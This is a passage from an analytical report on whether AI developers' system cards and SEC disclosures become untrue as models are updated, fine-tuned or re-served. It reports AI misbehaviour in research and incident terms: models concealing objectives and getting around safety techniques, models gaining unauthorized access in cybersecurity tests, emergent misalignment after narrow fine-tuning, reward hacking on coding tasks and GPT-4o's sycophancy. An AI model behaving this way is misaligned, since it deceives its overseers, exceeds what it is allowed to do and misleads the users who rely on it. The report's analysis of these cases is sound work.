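### AI developers on the stock market

These rules now apply to Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. On June 1, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). It publicly filed the statement on Form S-1 on October 26, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT since November 19. They opened at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The share sale raised about $81 billion.

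SpaceX had gone public in June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies it as the owner of xAI, which develops the Grok models. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Cooley and Wachtell as law firms working on it. Constantin nevertheless described Anthropic in November as the first big "pure-play" AI stock, meaning the stock of a company whose main business is AI. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have been public for many years, and Rule 10b-5 also covers their statements about their models.

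The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusually long. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that it makes up about 30% of the filing. The equivalent section of Meta's IPO filing had 15,600 words, according to a chart published with *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic also listed its public statements about the dangers of AI as a risk, warning that they "may be used against us in litigation".

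Anthropic's statements to investors about its safety practices mostly described what might go wrong. It admitted that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and check the matching safety measures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This candid disclosure bears on scienter, because a company that is less able to measure its models is less likely to know when something it has published about them is no longer true.

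Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic's filing played down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make it sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors have fewer definite safety promises to hold Anthropic to, since a risk-factor warning that a safeguard may fail is hard to prove false.

Rule 10b-5 can also reach public statements outside the filing that would reasonably influence investors, which could include a system card or a web page. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic says, "We conduct systematic evaluations at defined intervals" to detect warning signs. That sentence is in the present tense, describes a practice and has no end date. If the company abandoned the practice and left the sentence up, an investor could compare it with Quaker's debt guideline more easily than he could compare most of the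 S-1 with it.

### One safety statement, step by step

Anthropic said in its preliminary prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors, that it had deployed safeguards intended to detect and block the misuse and misbehavior of its models. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes the company's qualification that these safeguards "are incomplete", may be outdated, "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", or may not work as intended.

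Suppose that in February 2027 Anthropic updates one of the Claude models it sells to the general public. Students have complained that the model blocks harmless homework questions, so the update removes the filter that stops dangerous biology requests. Anthropic doesn't announce the removal.

Investors would have no claim under section 11 if the statement was accurate in November 2026, when Anthropic sold the shares. Anthropic would also have no duty to correct the statement in February, because it was not wrong when the company made it. If Anthropic had removed the filter in early November, while the S-1 was still awaiting approval, it would have had to consider whether to amend the document before the sale.

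Whether Anthropic had a duty to update would depend first on the court. An investor would lose in the Seventh Circuit. Anthropic is based in California, where the federal appeals court has not clearly decided the question. The investor could argue for a duty in the First, Second and Third Circuits, but the statement's wording would weaken his case. Anthropic did not name a filter, a model or a success rate, and if it still ran its cybersecurity filters, it would still have safeguards deployed. The statement is probably too general to have become outdated. The result might well be different if the company had written that every Claude model open to the public has a filter for dangerous biology, since a reader would expect a specific safeguard to stay in place until he heard otherwise.

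The qualifications would help Anthropic less than they appear to, because they cover only the risk that safeguards may fail or that someone may get past them. An investor reading them would not learn that the company might remove a safeguard itself.

The removal would also have to be material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. A reasonable investor may well not have seen it that way. Removing a filter that annoys customers might increase sales, so a shareholder could welcome a change that would alarm a biosecurity expert. But Anthropic would have trouble arguing that safety doesn't matter to its share price, because it has warned that any safety-related controversy or incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants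 To Set The Rules*).

Scienter would be fairly easy to show on these facts because the company removed the filter deliberately, but an investor would still have to prove that the people responsible for its public statements knew or were reckless. Scienter would be much harder to show if Anthropic had left the filter running and retraining had made the model's dangerous answers harder for the filter to recognize. The case would then depend on whether anyone had tested the model and the filter together and what they found. Anthropic's warning that safeguards may fail to operate as intended would also describe that situation well, at least until the company knew that the filter had failed.

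Even if no court required an update in February, staying silent indefinitely would carry some risk for Anthropic. A listed company has to describe its risks again in its annual report, and Anthropic's first is due by the end of March 2027. Repeating the old sentence there would be a new statement, and a court would judge it by the facts in March.

In early 2018 Google discovered a software bug in Google+, its former social network, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, let shareholders sue over those reports because they alleged that something Alphabet had presented as a possibility had already happened. The shareholders did not need a duty to update, because Alphabet made the statements after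 it found the bug.

Anthropic's S-1 also contains a safety statement that a model update could not make false. Four of the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Mills reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This statement describes an investigation of past events, so it would remain true even if a new Claude model did try to evade oversight. But if an engineer rechecked the old logs and found that one of the four models had hidden its actions, the account would have been wrong from the start. Anthropic might reply that it had only reported what it found, and had done so accurately. A court could still find a duty to correct, which the Seventh Circuit also recognizes.

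In all of these examples, the people who could sue under Rule 10b-5 are those who bought or sold Anthropic's securities and lost money because of the misleading statement. A hospital that chose Claude because of its safeguards could not sue under the rule unless it had also traded those securities, and a member of the public could not sue under it for harm caused by the missing filter.

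## Which statements in a system card still speak after release

If a hospital reads a system card three months after the model's release, the parts that report past events will be as accurate as they were on the first day, but other parts may have become untrue. Two of the four conditions for a duty to update help tell these parts apart: the statement must still be in effect, and someone must still be relying on it.

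### Five sentences

A dated statement reports what somebody found at a given time, while a standing statement describes the model with no time limit. It also matters whether "the model" means a fixed snapshot or an alias. The table sorts five invented sentences by both distinctions.

| Sentence | Dated or standing | Snapshot or alias | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In March the model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful test requests" | Dated | The snapshot tested in March | Only a mistake in the test or in the report of it |
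| "The model refuses harmful requests" | Standing | An alias, unless the card names a snapshot | An update after which the model often complies |
| "All outputs pass through a filter" | Standing | Neither: it describes the system around the weights | One product or customer without the filter |
| "We judge the risk to be low" | Standing, unless the developer dates its opinion | Usually the released snapshot, together with its safeguards and users | A change in the developer's opinion |
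| "The model scores 70% on test T" | Dated if the card identifies the version tested, otherwise standing | Either, depending on the card | A new version behind the same name that scores differently |

No later event can change the March result, but the developer may find that the result was wrong from the start. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. In this report's terms, that was a correction rather than an update, because Astra had not changed.

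The statement that a model refuses harmful requests is less likely to become false than it seems if it describes a snapshot. The weights stay the same, so the model's own tendency to refuse does too. If a user finds a new trick that gets around its refusals, the weakness was there all along. If the statement describes an alias, the developer's next update could make it false, though it is hard to say at what point. A model that refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests fits the description and one that refuses 300 does not, but one that refuses 850 is a borderline case.

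System cards often compare models, and a comparison can go out of date when either model changes. OpenAI wrote that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The claim could become untrue if OpenAI retrained Astra or improved Sol.

The sentence about the filter is the easiest to falsify because it begins with "all". On September 3, OpenAI similarly wrote that it had added monitoring for misaligned behavior to "all tool-using inference" (every run in which the model can use tools) in its external deployment of Astra. Later that month, it reported that it had extended the monitoring to dots, its always-on agents. If it had launched dots without the monitoring, the earlier statement would have become false even though the weights had not changed.

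A risk judgment can become untrue without any change to the model or the system. In its September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The earlier assessment was still an accurate record of Anthropic's past view, but not of its current one. Chief Judge Newman accepted in the Time Warner case that a company may have to update an opinion, and that duty might reasonably apply to a developer that has published "we judge the risk to be low" and no longer believes it.

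Test scores are harder to classify. The present tense in "scores 70%" suggests a lasting property, but most readers know that the score comes from a test run on a particular day. The test can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test that includes questions about images. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 outscored Opus 5 by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, but a buyer comparing scores from different cards could easily think they are.

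Standing statements about an alias or about the system around the weights are therefore the most likely to need an update. In practice, a standing statement about the weights of a named snapshot is nearly as durable as a dated one.

### Whether a recording speaks when made or when heard

This sorting assumes that a standing sentence in a published document applies to the time when someone reads it. One could also say that the developer made the statement once, on the day of publication, and that it was true or false as of that day. Philosophers of language have debated a version of this problem involving answering machines.

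*The Answering Machine Paradox* (Sidelle 2020, first printed in 1991) starts from the rule, accepted by almost everyone in the field, that "I" refers to the person speaking, "here" to the place and "now" to the time. It seems to follow that nobody can truthfully say "I am not here now". But people used to record that sentence on their answering machines, and callers correctly understood that the person they were calling was out.

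Sidelle's answer is that the owner uses the machine to make the statement to each caller at the time of the call, not when he records it, and "now" refers to the time of the call. This view gets some support from the fact that an owner who sits at home and lets the machine answer is lying to the caller, while he tells the truth with the same tape when he is out. The legal idea of a continuing representation is very similar. Michaelson (2014), in *Shifty Characters*, likewise holds that each playback of a recording can have its own meaning and be true or false in its own right.

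If system cards worked the same way, a developer would be telling each new reader that its model refuses harmful requests. The developer could then be truthful to someone who reads that sentence in September but mislead someone who reads it in December.

But a system card, unlike an answering machine message, has a date on it. A caller doesn't know or care when the message was recorded, so "now" is useful to him only if it means the time of his call. OpenAI's overview of Astra began with the words "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra", and nobody who reads them in December thinks that Astra came out that day. A rule that always picks the time of reading therefore gets some sentences wrong, and a rule that always picks the time of writing gets others wrong.

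In *On Detonating*, Radulescu (2025) proposes a more flexible account, in which a speaker who uses "now" sets a condition and the word refers to the time when something meets it. The owner of an answering machine sets the condition that someone calls, so "now" in the greeting refers to the time of the call. OpenAI's "today" refers to September 3, when its condition was met. Neither word always has to refer to the time of recording or the time of hearing.

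This raises the question of how to tell which condition the speaker set. Bianchi (2013), in *How to do things with recorded words*, considers what act a recorded sentence performs, for example whether it is a threat or only a line from a film. She gives weight to the speaker's intentions but distinguishes her "weak" view from a strong one, in which unrestricted intentions would produce absurd results. A similar restriction makes sense for system cards. A developer's staff may privately regard a card as a historical record, but that shouldn't settle the matter if the company presents it to buyers as a description of the product on sale.

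It feels strange to say that the owner of an answering machine is making a statement while he is asleep. And if he has come home and forgotten that the machine is on, the caller hears something false, but nobody has lied. These cases are a reason to separate when a statement applies from whether anyone is to blame for it, as the law does.

### Taking a statement back

John MacFarlane argues in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) that a person who asserts something commits to retracting it if it proves untrue. On that account, an assertion stays in force until the speaker retracts it, so a developer that leaves its card online would still have some obligation regarding what it wrote.

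A theory of retraction is less help than it seems, because a speaker has to retract only what was untrue of the time he was talking about, and we need to know which time that was before we can apply the theory. Someone who said on Monday that it was raining has nothing to retract on a dry Tuesday. But a shopkeeper has to change the sign giving his opening hours when the hours change, because passers-by rely on it for the hours on the day they read it. The March result is like the remark about the rain, and the sentence about the filter is like the sign.

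*The Intent to Deceive* (1977), by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, lists eight ways of deceiving a person, four by doing something and four by failing to do something. One of the failures is letting a person continue in a false belief. A developer does this if it weakens a model's refusals, knows that buyers still think the model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and doesn't correct them.

A rival company that learned the model had changed and didn't mention it would also leave buyers with a false belief, yet few people would say that the rival owed them an announcement. The developer's position is different because it gave them the belief. Chisholm and Feehan's category therefore fits the developer well only if its system card led people to believe something about the model as it is today, and a developer has a good argument that it did not.

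### What readers know about the date

The argument is that everyone knows a system card describes a model on its release date. Anthropic publishes a card alongside each release and calls the tests in it "pre-deployment evaluations". OpenAI prints the publication date at the top of its cards. Software buyers also know that software changes. On this view, a buyer who reads a September card in December as if it were new has made his own mistake, and the developer has said nothing that is now false.

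This argument is surely right about the March result. It is also right about most test scores, and about remarks such as OpenAI's that Astra was the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Three replies to it might succeed for the standing sentences.

A card's date helps only readers who know that the model has changed since, and OpenAI sometimes updates a model without renaming it. It did this with GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, both in ChatGPT and for companies that connect their own software to it, and with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October. OpenAI had described those two models on September 22 in an appendix to the Astra card. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate OpenAI document dated October 7, covers the updated versions. The Astra card's change log ends on September 29, so a buyer who found the appendix first would see the right product name and a recent date,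 but would not learn from the log that a newer version had replaced the one described.

This reply is much weaker against Anthropic. In November Anthropic announced that it had "upgraded" Claude Fable. It kept the family name but changed the version number from 5.1 to 5.2, so a buyer can tell that the older card belongs to a different model.

**The developer keeps linking to the page.** A developer that links to an old card from a current web page is offering that card to readers today. Anthropic's documentation for software developers describes one linked card as "Detailed documentation of Claude Opus 4.6", with no date beside it. People read such documentation much as they read a product manual, without treating its date as a limit on what it covers. The estate in the grouse moor case did something comparable when it kept negotiating without withdrawing its email.

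How far a reader can treat a system card as current depends on where it is linked. A buyer who finds the link on a page that sells the current model can reasonably assume the card describes what he would get. He has less reason to assume this if he finds it in an archive of past releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* falls in between, since it lists the company's cards together and gives a date for each, such as October 13, 2026 for the latest revision of the Gemini 4 Argon card.

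A minor edit to a system card is weak evidence that anyone has reviewed its statements. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks revisions to such pages, recorded that OpenAI changed its GPT-5 card on September 5, 2026, more than a year after the model's release. OpenAI replaced some links to related material and left the safety assessment unchanged. The page was evidently still in use, but a company can update links across a whole site without anyone rereading the text.

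**Buyers cannot rerun the tests.** OpenAI built one of its main sets of safety tests from real conversations with its products and ran them on the model without the products' safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests for its September card in-house, some of them on the version without refusal training. A hospital can try its own questions and run the public benchmarks, but it cannot repeat these tests to see whether the old results still hold.

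A buyer's inability to check an old figure doesn't show that the card describes the present system, though it is a real disadvantage and might sensibly lead the buyer to trust the figure less. It better supports requiring the developer to disclose changes when a statement does cover the period after release, because the developer has the tests and knows what it changed.

The argument that a system card describes a product only as of its publication date therefore holds for reports of past tests, as long as the developer presents them only as reports. It fails for an ongoing claim about a product that has since changed under the same name, and it is weakest when the developer still directs buyers to that claim.

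### A true sentence that misleads

Even a dated result can mislead readers, depending on how the developer uses it. Suppose a model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful test requests in March. In June the developer retrains it because users find it too preachy, repeats the test, and finds that the model now refuses 700. In December the product page still displays the March result, with its date, directly above the sign-up button.

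That statement is true, but the number of requests the model fails to refuse has risen from 20 to 300, and a buyer will naturally treat the March figure as a guide to the model he is about to use. This makes the statement a half-truth in Justice Sotomayor's sense. O'Flanagan's figure for his takings misled his buyer in the same way.

If the sentence appeared only in the dated March card, and the developer didn't direct buyers to it in December, silence about the June test would be closer to a pure omission. But by using the same words on the product page, the developer presents them as true now.

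The developer can fix this without deleting the old result. METR (2026) contributed a section to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9. METR introduced its findings as "METR's observations from September 23" and told readers that it had since completed another assessment, using much more internal information from Anthropic. It also said that the later assessment calls the version tested in September "Model 3 Early", so that readers could match the two. The September findings remain in the card as a record of what METR thought then, and nobody who reads the introduction should mistake them for its latest view.

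### What a date or disclaimer can do

A clear date can limit a statement that would otherwise continue to apply after publication. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) described the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks "As of this model card's date of publication". Google has since released Gemini 4, but the sentence is still true. Lord Reed recognized limits of this kind in the grouse moor case, and holding a speaker to a period they had expressly excluded would be hard to justify.

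Most of the wording in recent system cards that ties statements to a particular time or version applies only to test results. In the Astra card, OpenAI wrote of its earlier models that "the values published at launch reflect the versions evaluated at that time". In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that, unless it specified otherwise, "evaluations in this system card are from the final snapshots". Anthropic's wording is arguably more useful than a date, because customers can compare the version in the card with the version their software calls. Neither sentence puts a time limit on descriptions of filters or monitoring systems elsewhere in the same card.

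The evidence in a document can also be older than its publication date. METR's observations were almost seven weeks old when Anthropic published them. A reader who knows only the publication date may think the findings are more recent than they are.

Some disclaimers can themselves mislead readers. OpenAI tells readers of the Astra card that figures for older models "may vary slightly from values published at launch", and it used the same words in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. This wording is reasonable for small differences between versions and for noise in the tests. But if a later version's refusal rate had fallen from 98% to 70%, "slightly" would reassure readers who ought to worry, leaving them worse off than if there were no disclaimer.

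A developer may encourage readers to rely on a document by saying it will keep the document up to date. In its June card for the first release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that "we are continually iterating on our models", and added that it planned to publish an updated card when it made the models generally available. Google DeepMind says only that it "may" update its cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, lists a change log first in its contents. A reader who finds nothing in the log about a safeguard has some reason to think the safeguard is unchanged, and more reason than if he had read the same card text in an old PDF.

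A disclaimer of this kind does not cover a change that the developer already knows about. A buyer who reads "the model may change" does not learn that it changed last week. Shareholders complained of a similar gap in Alphabet's reports after the Google+ bug. A disclaimer on page 12 also does not help when a salesperson copies the sentence about the filter into a proposal without the date. When the company sends that proposal, it makes a new statement that has to be true on that day.

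### When reliance on a public document ends

The readers of a system card make their decisions at different times, so no single date ends their reliance the way the contract date did in *With v O'Flanagan*. We have to ask instead what the document is for, as the House of Lords did with the prospectus in *Peek v Gurney*. A system card is partly for people deciding whether and how to use a particular model, so it seems fair to let them rely on its standing statements for as long as the developer offers the model under the name in the card.

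The developer can end that period early by retiring the model, or by replacing the card with a newer one where readers of the old one will see it. A separate document elsewhere on the site is less effective because many readers will never find it. A new version number has largely the same effect as replacing the card, since a company about to buy Fable 5.2 has little excuse for relying on what Anthropic wrote about 5.1. A historian who cites the March result in 2030 relies on it only as a fact about March, so later changes to the model don't affect him.

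Customers who pay by the month or by usage are the most difficult group. It makes more sense to tie their reliance to decisions they actually make, such as renewing a contract or starting to use the model for something riskier, than to the first sign-up or to every request. If reliance ended at sign-up, a developer could remove a safeguard the next day and owe them nothing, and if every request counted as a new decision, reliance would never pause.

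Reliance can also continue between such decisions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to answer patients' messages at night, and switched off its own filter because the developer stated in the system card that all outputs pass through one. The hospital now depends on that statement every night, even if no one there opens the card again. The developer may never have heard of this hospital, but it knows that customers plan their own precautions around the ones it describes. If the developer removes its filter, the hospital's reliance should end only after the developer has told its customers and the hospital has had time to switch its own filter back on.

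## How fine-tuning and deployment changes make a document untrue

People often make a system card untrue without knowing it, because they change a model for one purpose and its behavior shifts in an area they weren't thinking about. A hospital might train a model on its old discharge notes so that it writes better ones, and the model might then start answering dangerous questions it used to refuse. The staff who trained it would have had no particular reason to reread what the developer wrote about refusals. By contrast, a developer that deliberately removes a filter knows which sentence in its system card it has made untrue.

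### Harmless training data

Researchers have known since 2023 that this can happen. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular datasets of ordinary questions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers received a 5.

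| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

A statement that Llama-2 almost never helps with harmful requests would have been accurate for the original model but wrong for all three retrained versions. The retrained models seemed to comply more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so a developer that reported only an average could understate the risk in those categories. Adding examples of safe answers to the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after training on Alpaca from 31.8%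 to around 20%, still well above the original model's 5.5%.

Both of those models are now old. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran similar experiments on two small open models at Canada's National Research Council. They repeated each training run five times, producing 150 fine-tuned versions. On a test of 440 unsafe requests, fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the order of the training examples, could produce one model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%.

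Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, and this did far less damage. The damage therefore seems to come more from new material in the training data than from training itself.

A year later, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, reported more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four open models on five harmless datasets, most of them tasks with checkable answers such as school mathematics, and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally got worse during the first passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model had become more harmful on average. The two largest were about as safe as before, and the fourth had become safer.

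Medical fine-tuning is closer to what a hospital would do. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions about subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. A medical version called UltraMedical did so for 61.2%, and another medical fine-tune of Llama for 4.8%.

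A larger model can lose more safety than a smaller one when it is adapted for medical use. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with medical versions of each. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.

Two tests can also give conflicting results for models with the same name. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical training made three families of models less safe but consistently improved the safety of UltraMedical, which did so badly in the test by Li and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions, and controlling a robot in a clinic is a different task from answering questions about poison. Still, a salesperson for UltraMedical could truthfully cite the improvement, while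 a competitor could truthfully cite the poor result from Li and colleagues.

These studies show that the original developer's safety results are poor evidence about the safety of a fine-tuned version that nobody has tested. They don't justify assuming that every fine-tuned model is unsafe.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The studies above used data that was harmless, or at least useful. Training on bad examples in one narrow subject can change a model's behavior well beyond that subject. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, with no other instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how the model became misaligned on questions unrelated to code, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

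Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict it in a survey. The paper's partial explanation is that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find.

The size of the effect varies widely. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by Dickson, who trained nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, against 0.07% without the training. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports much higher rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for three models fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance and sports. These rates are based on 168 questions from outside the training subject, with eight answers to each. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and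 colleagues, 2026) notes that the misbehavior also varies across test questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

Even the lowest of these rates, 0.68%, might matter to a customer. At that rate, a service would give 680 misaligned answers per 100,000 such questions instead of 70.

No sensible company would deliberately train a model on bad examples, as the researchers did in these experiments, but it could happen by accident. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. The subject of new training is therefore a bad guide to which statements in a system card need checking. An engineer who has retrained a model on code may have to recheck what the card says about deception.

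### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Developers also keep training their own models after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness without changing its name. It rolled out another update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

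OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term user feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on May 2 and explained that OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and feedback. One of them was a new reward signal, a score used in training to favor some answers over others. It was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

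OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

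By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

Whether any published document became untrue during those days depends on how it is read. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. It was still accurate as a statement of the company's goals, but a reader who took it as a description of ChatGPT would have been wrong. OpenAI probably didn't know this from the testers' unease before the launch, but it did know by Sunday. It responded by changing the model back, which is an alternative to updating the document because it makes the description accurate again. However, restoring the model doesn't help someone who had already quit a job on its advice.

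OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to communicate proactively about future updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It did not promise to revise its published system cards, which it says it writes for "big new launches".

### Changes behind a name

Five months after that promise, researchers found another large shift in an OpenAI model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional beliefs and recorded ChatGPT's responses over 20 turns. They compared their October 2025 results for one alias, "gpt-5-chat-latest", with another project's August results for the same alias. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful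 behavior, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was about the reverse.

Two different teams ran these tests, but a difference in method is unlikely to explain the change, because results for the older GPT-4o hardly moved between the same two rounds.

Improvements like this one can also make a document untrue. A document that described the model in August as prone to reinforcing delusions would have been wrong by October. An outdated warning would hurt OpenAI and perhaps a customer who chose a worse product because of it, but it is harder to say who else it would hurt.

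*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, partly by asking them whether certain numbers were prime. All 500 numbers tested in the first draft were prime. GPT-4 identified 97.6% of them correctly in March and only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could score perfectly on this test by always answering yes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task, and that OpenAI's retraining had changed which answer the model guessed.

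Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, using 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about chance. Much of the disagreement comes from which composites each group tested. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues had sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could handle the even ones. It also followed the instruction to reason step by step, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version did not and wrote about four.

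Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point still holds after this revision. A model acquires its abilities mainly in the first, very expensive stage of training. Fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and which developers do regularly, affects which of those abilities the model displays. GPT-4 may still have been able to reason about primes in June if someone had found the right prompt.

The distinction between what a model *can* do and what it *does* suggests that a system card's statements about capabilities should stay true longer than its statements about behavior. Unfortunately, the safety claims that customers rely on are mostly about behavior. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison is often able to explain it but has been trained not to, so a cheap round of retraining can change whether it refuses.

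Customers may get little warning when a model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies publish about changes to the models they serve. Eight kept public release notes, but only two of the nine explicitly flagged changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

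### Faults and settings outside the weights

In August 2025, people began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic had not retrained the models. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software that runs Claude.

The first bug, from August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

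The other two bugs affected the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities. On August 25, a configuration error began giving high probabilities to words that made no sense in context, so a person writing in English might find Thai characters in the reply. The third bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

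Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The complaints did not prompt an investigation until late August, and Anthropic deployed most of the fixes in the first half of September.

A benchmark score in Sonnet 4's documentation would have remained a true report of the original test, but how well it described what customers were getting depended on where they had bought access. The routing bug affected 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, while misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of the total through Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's. Rewriting a system card for a fault that lasts a few weeks would be excessive, though customers could reasonably expect a notice once Anthropic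 knew about it.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied how an AI evaluator shapes the preferences of AI agents that adapt to it. It ran the experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, using the dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as the evaluator, and found a strong effect in May and none in June. The paper concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update to the model. Given the Anthropic case, a change in the serving software seems at least possible too, though one case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a customer who had pinned that snapshot did not get the same behavior in both months.

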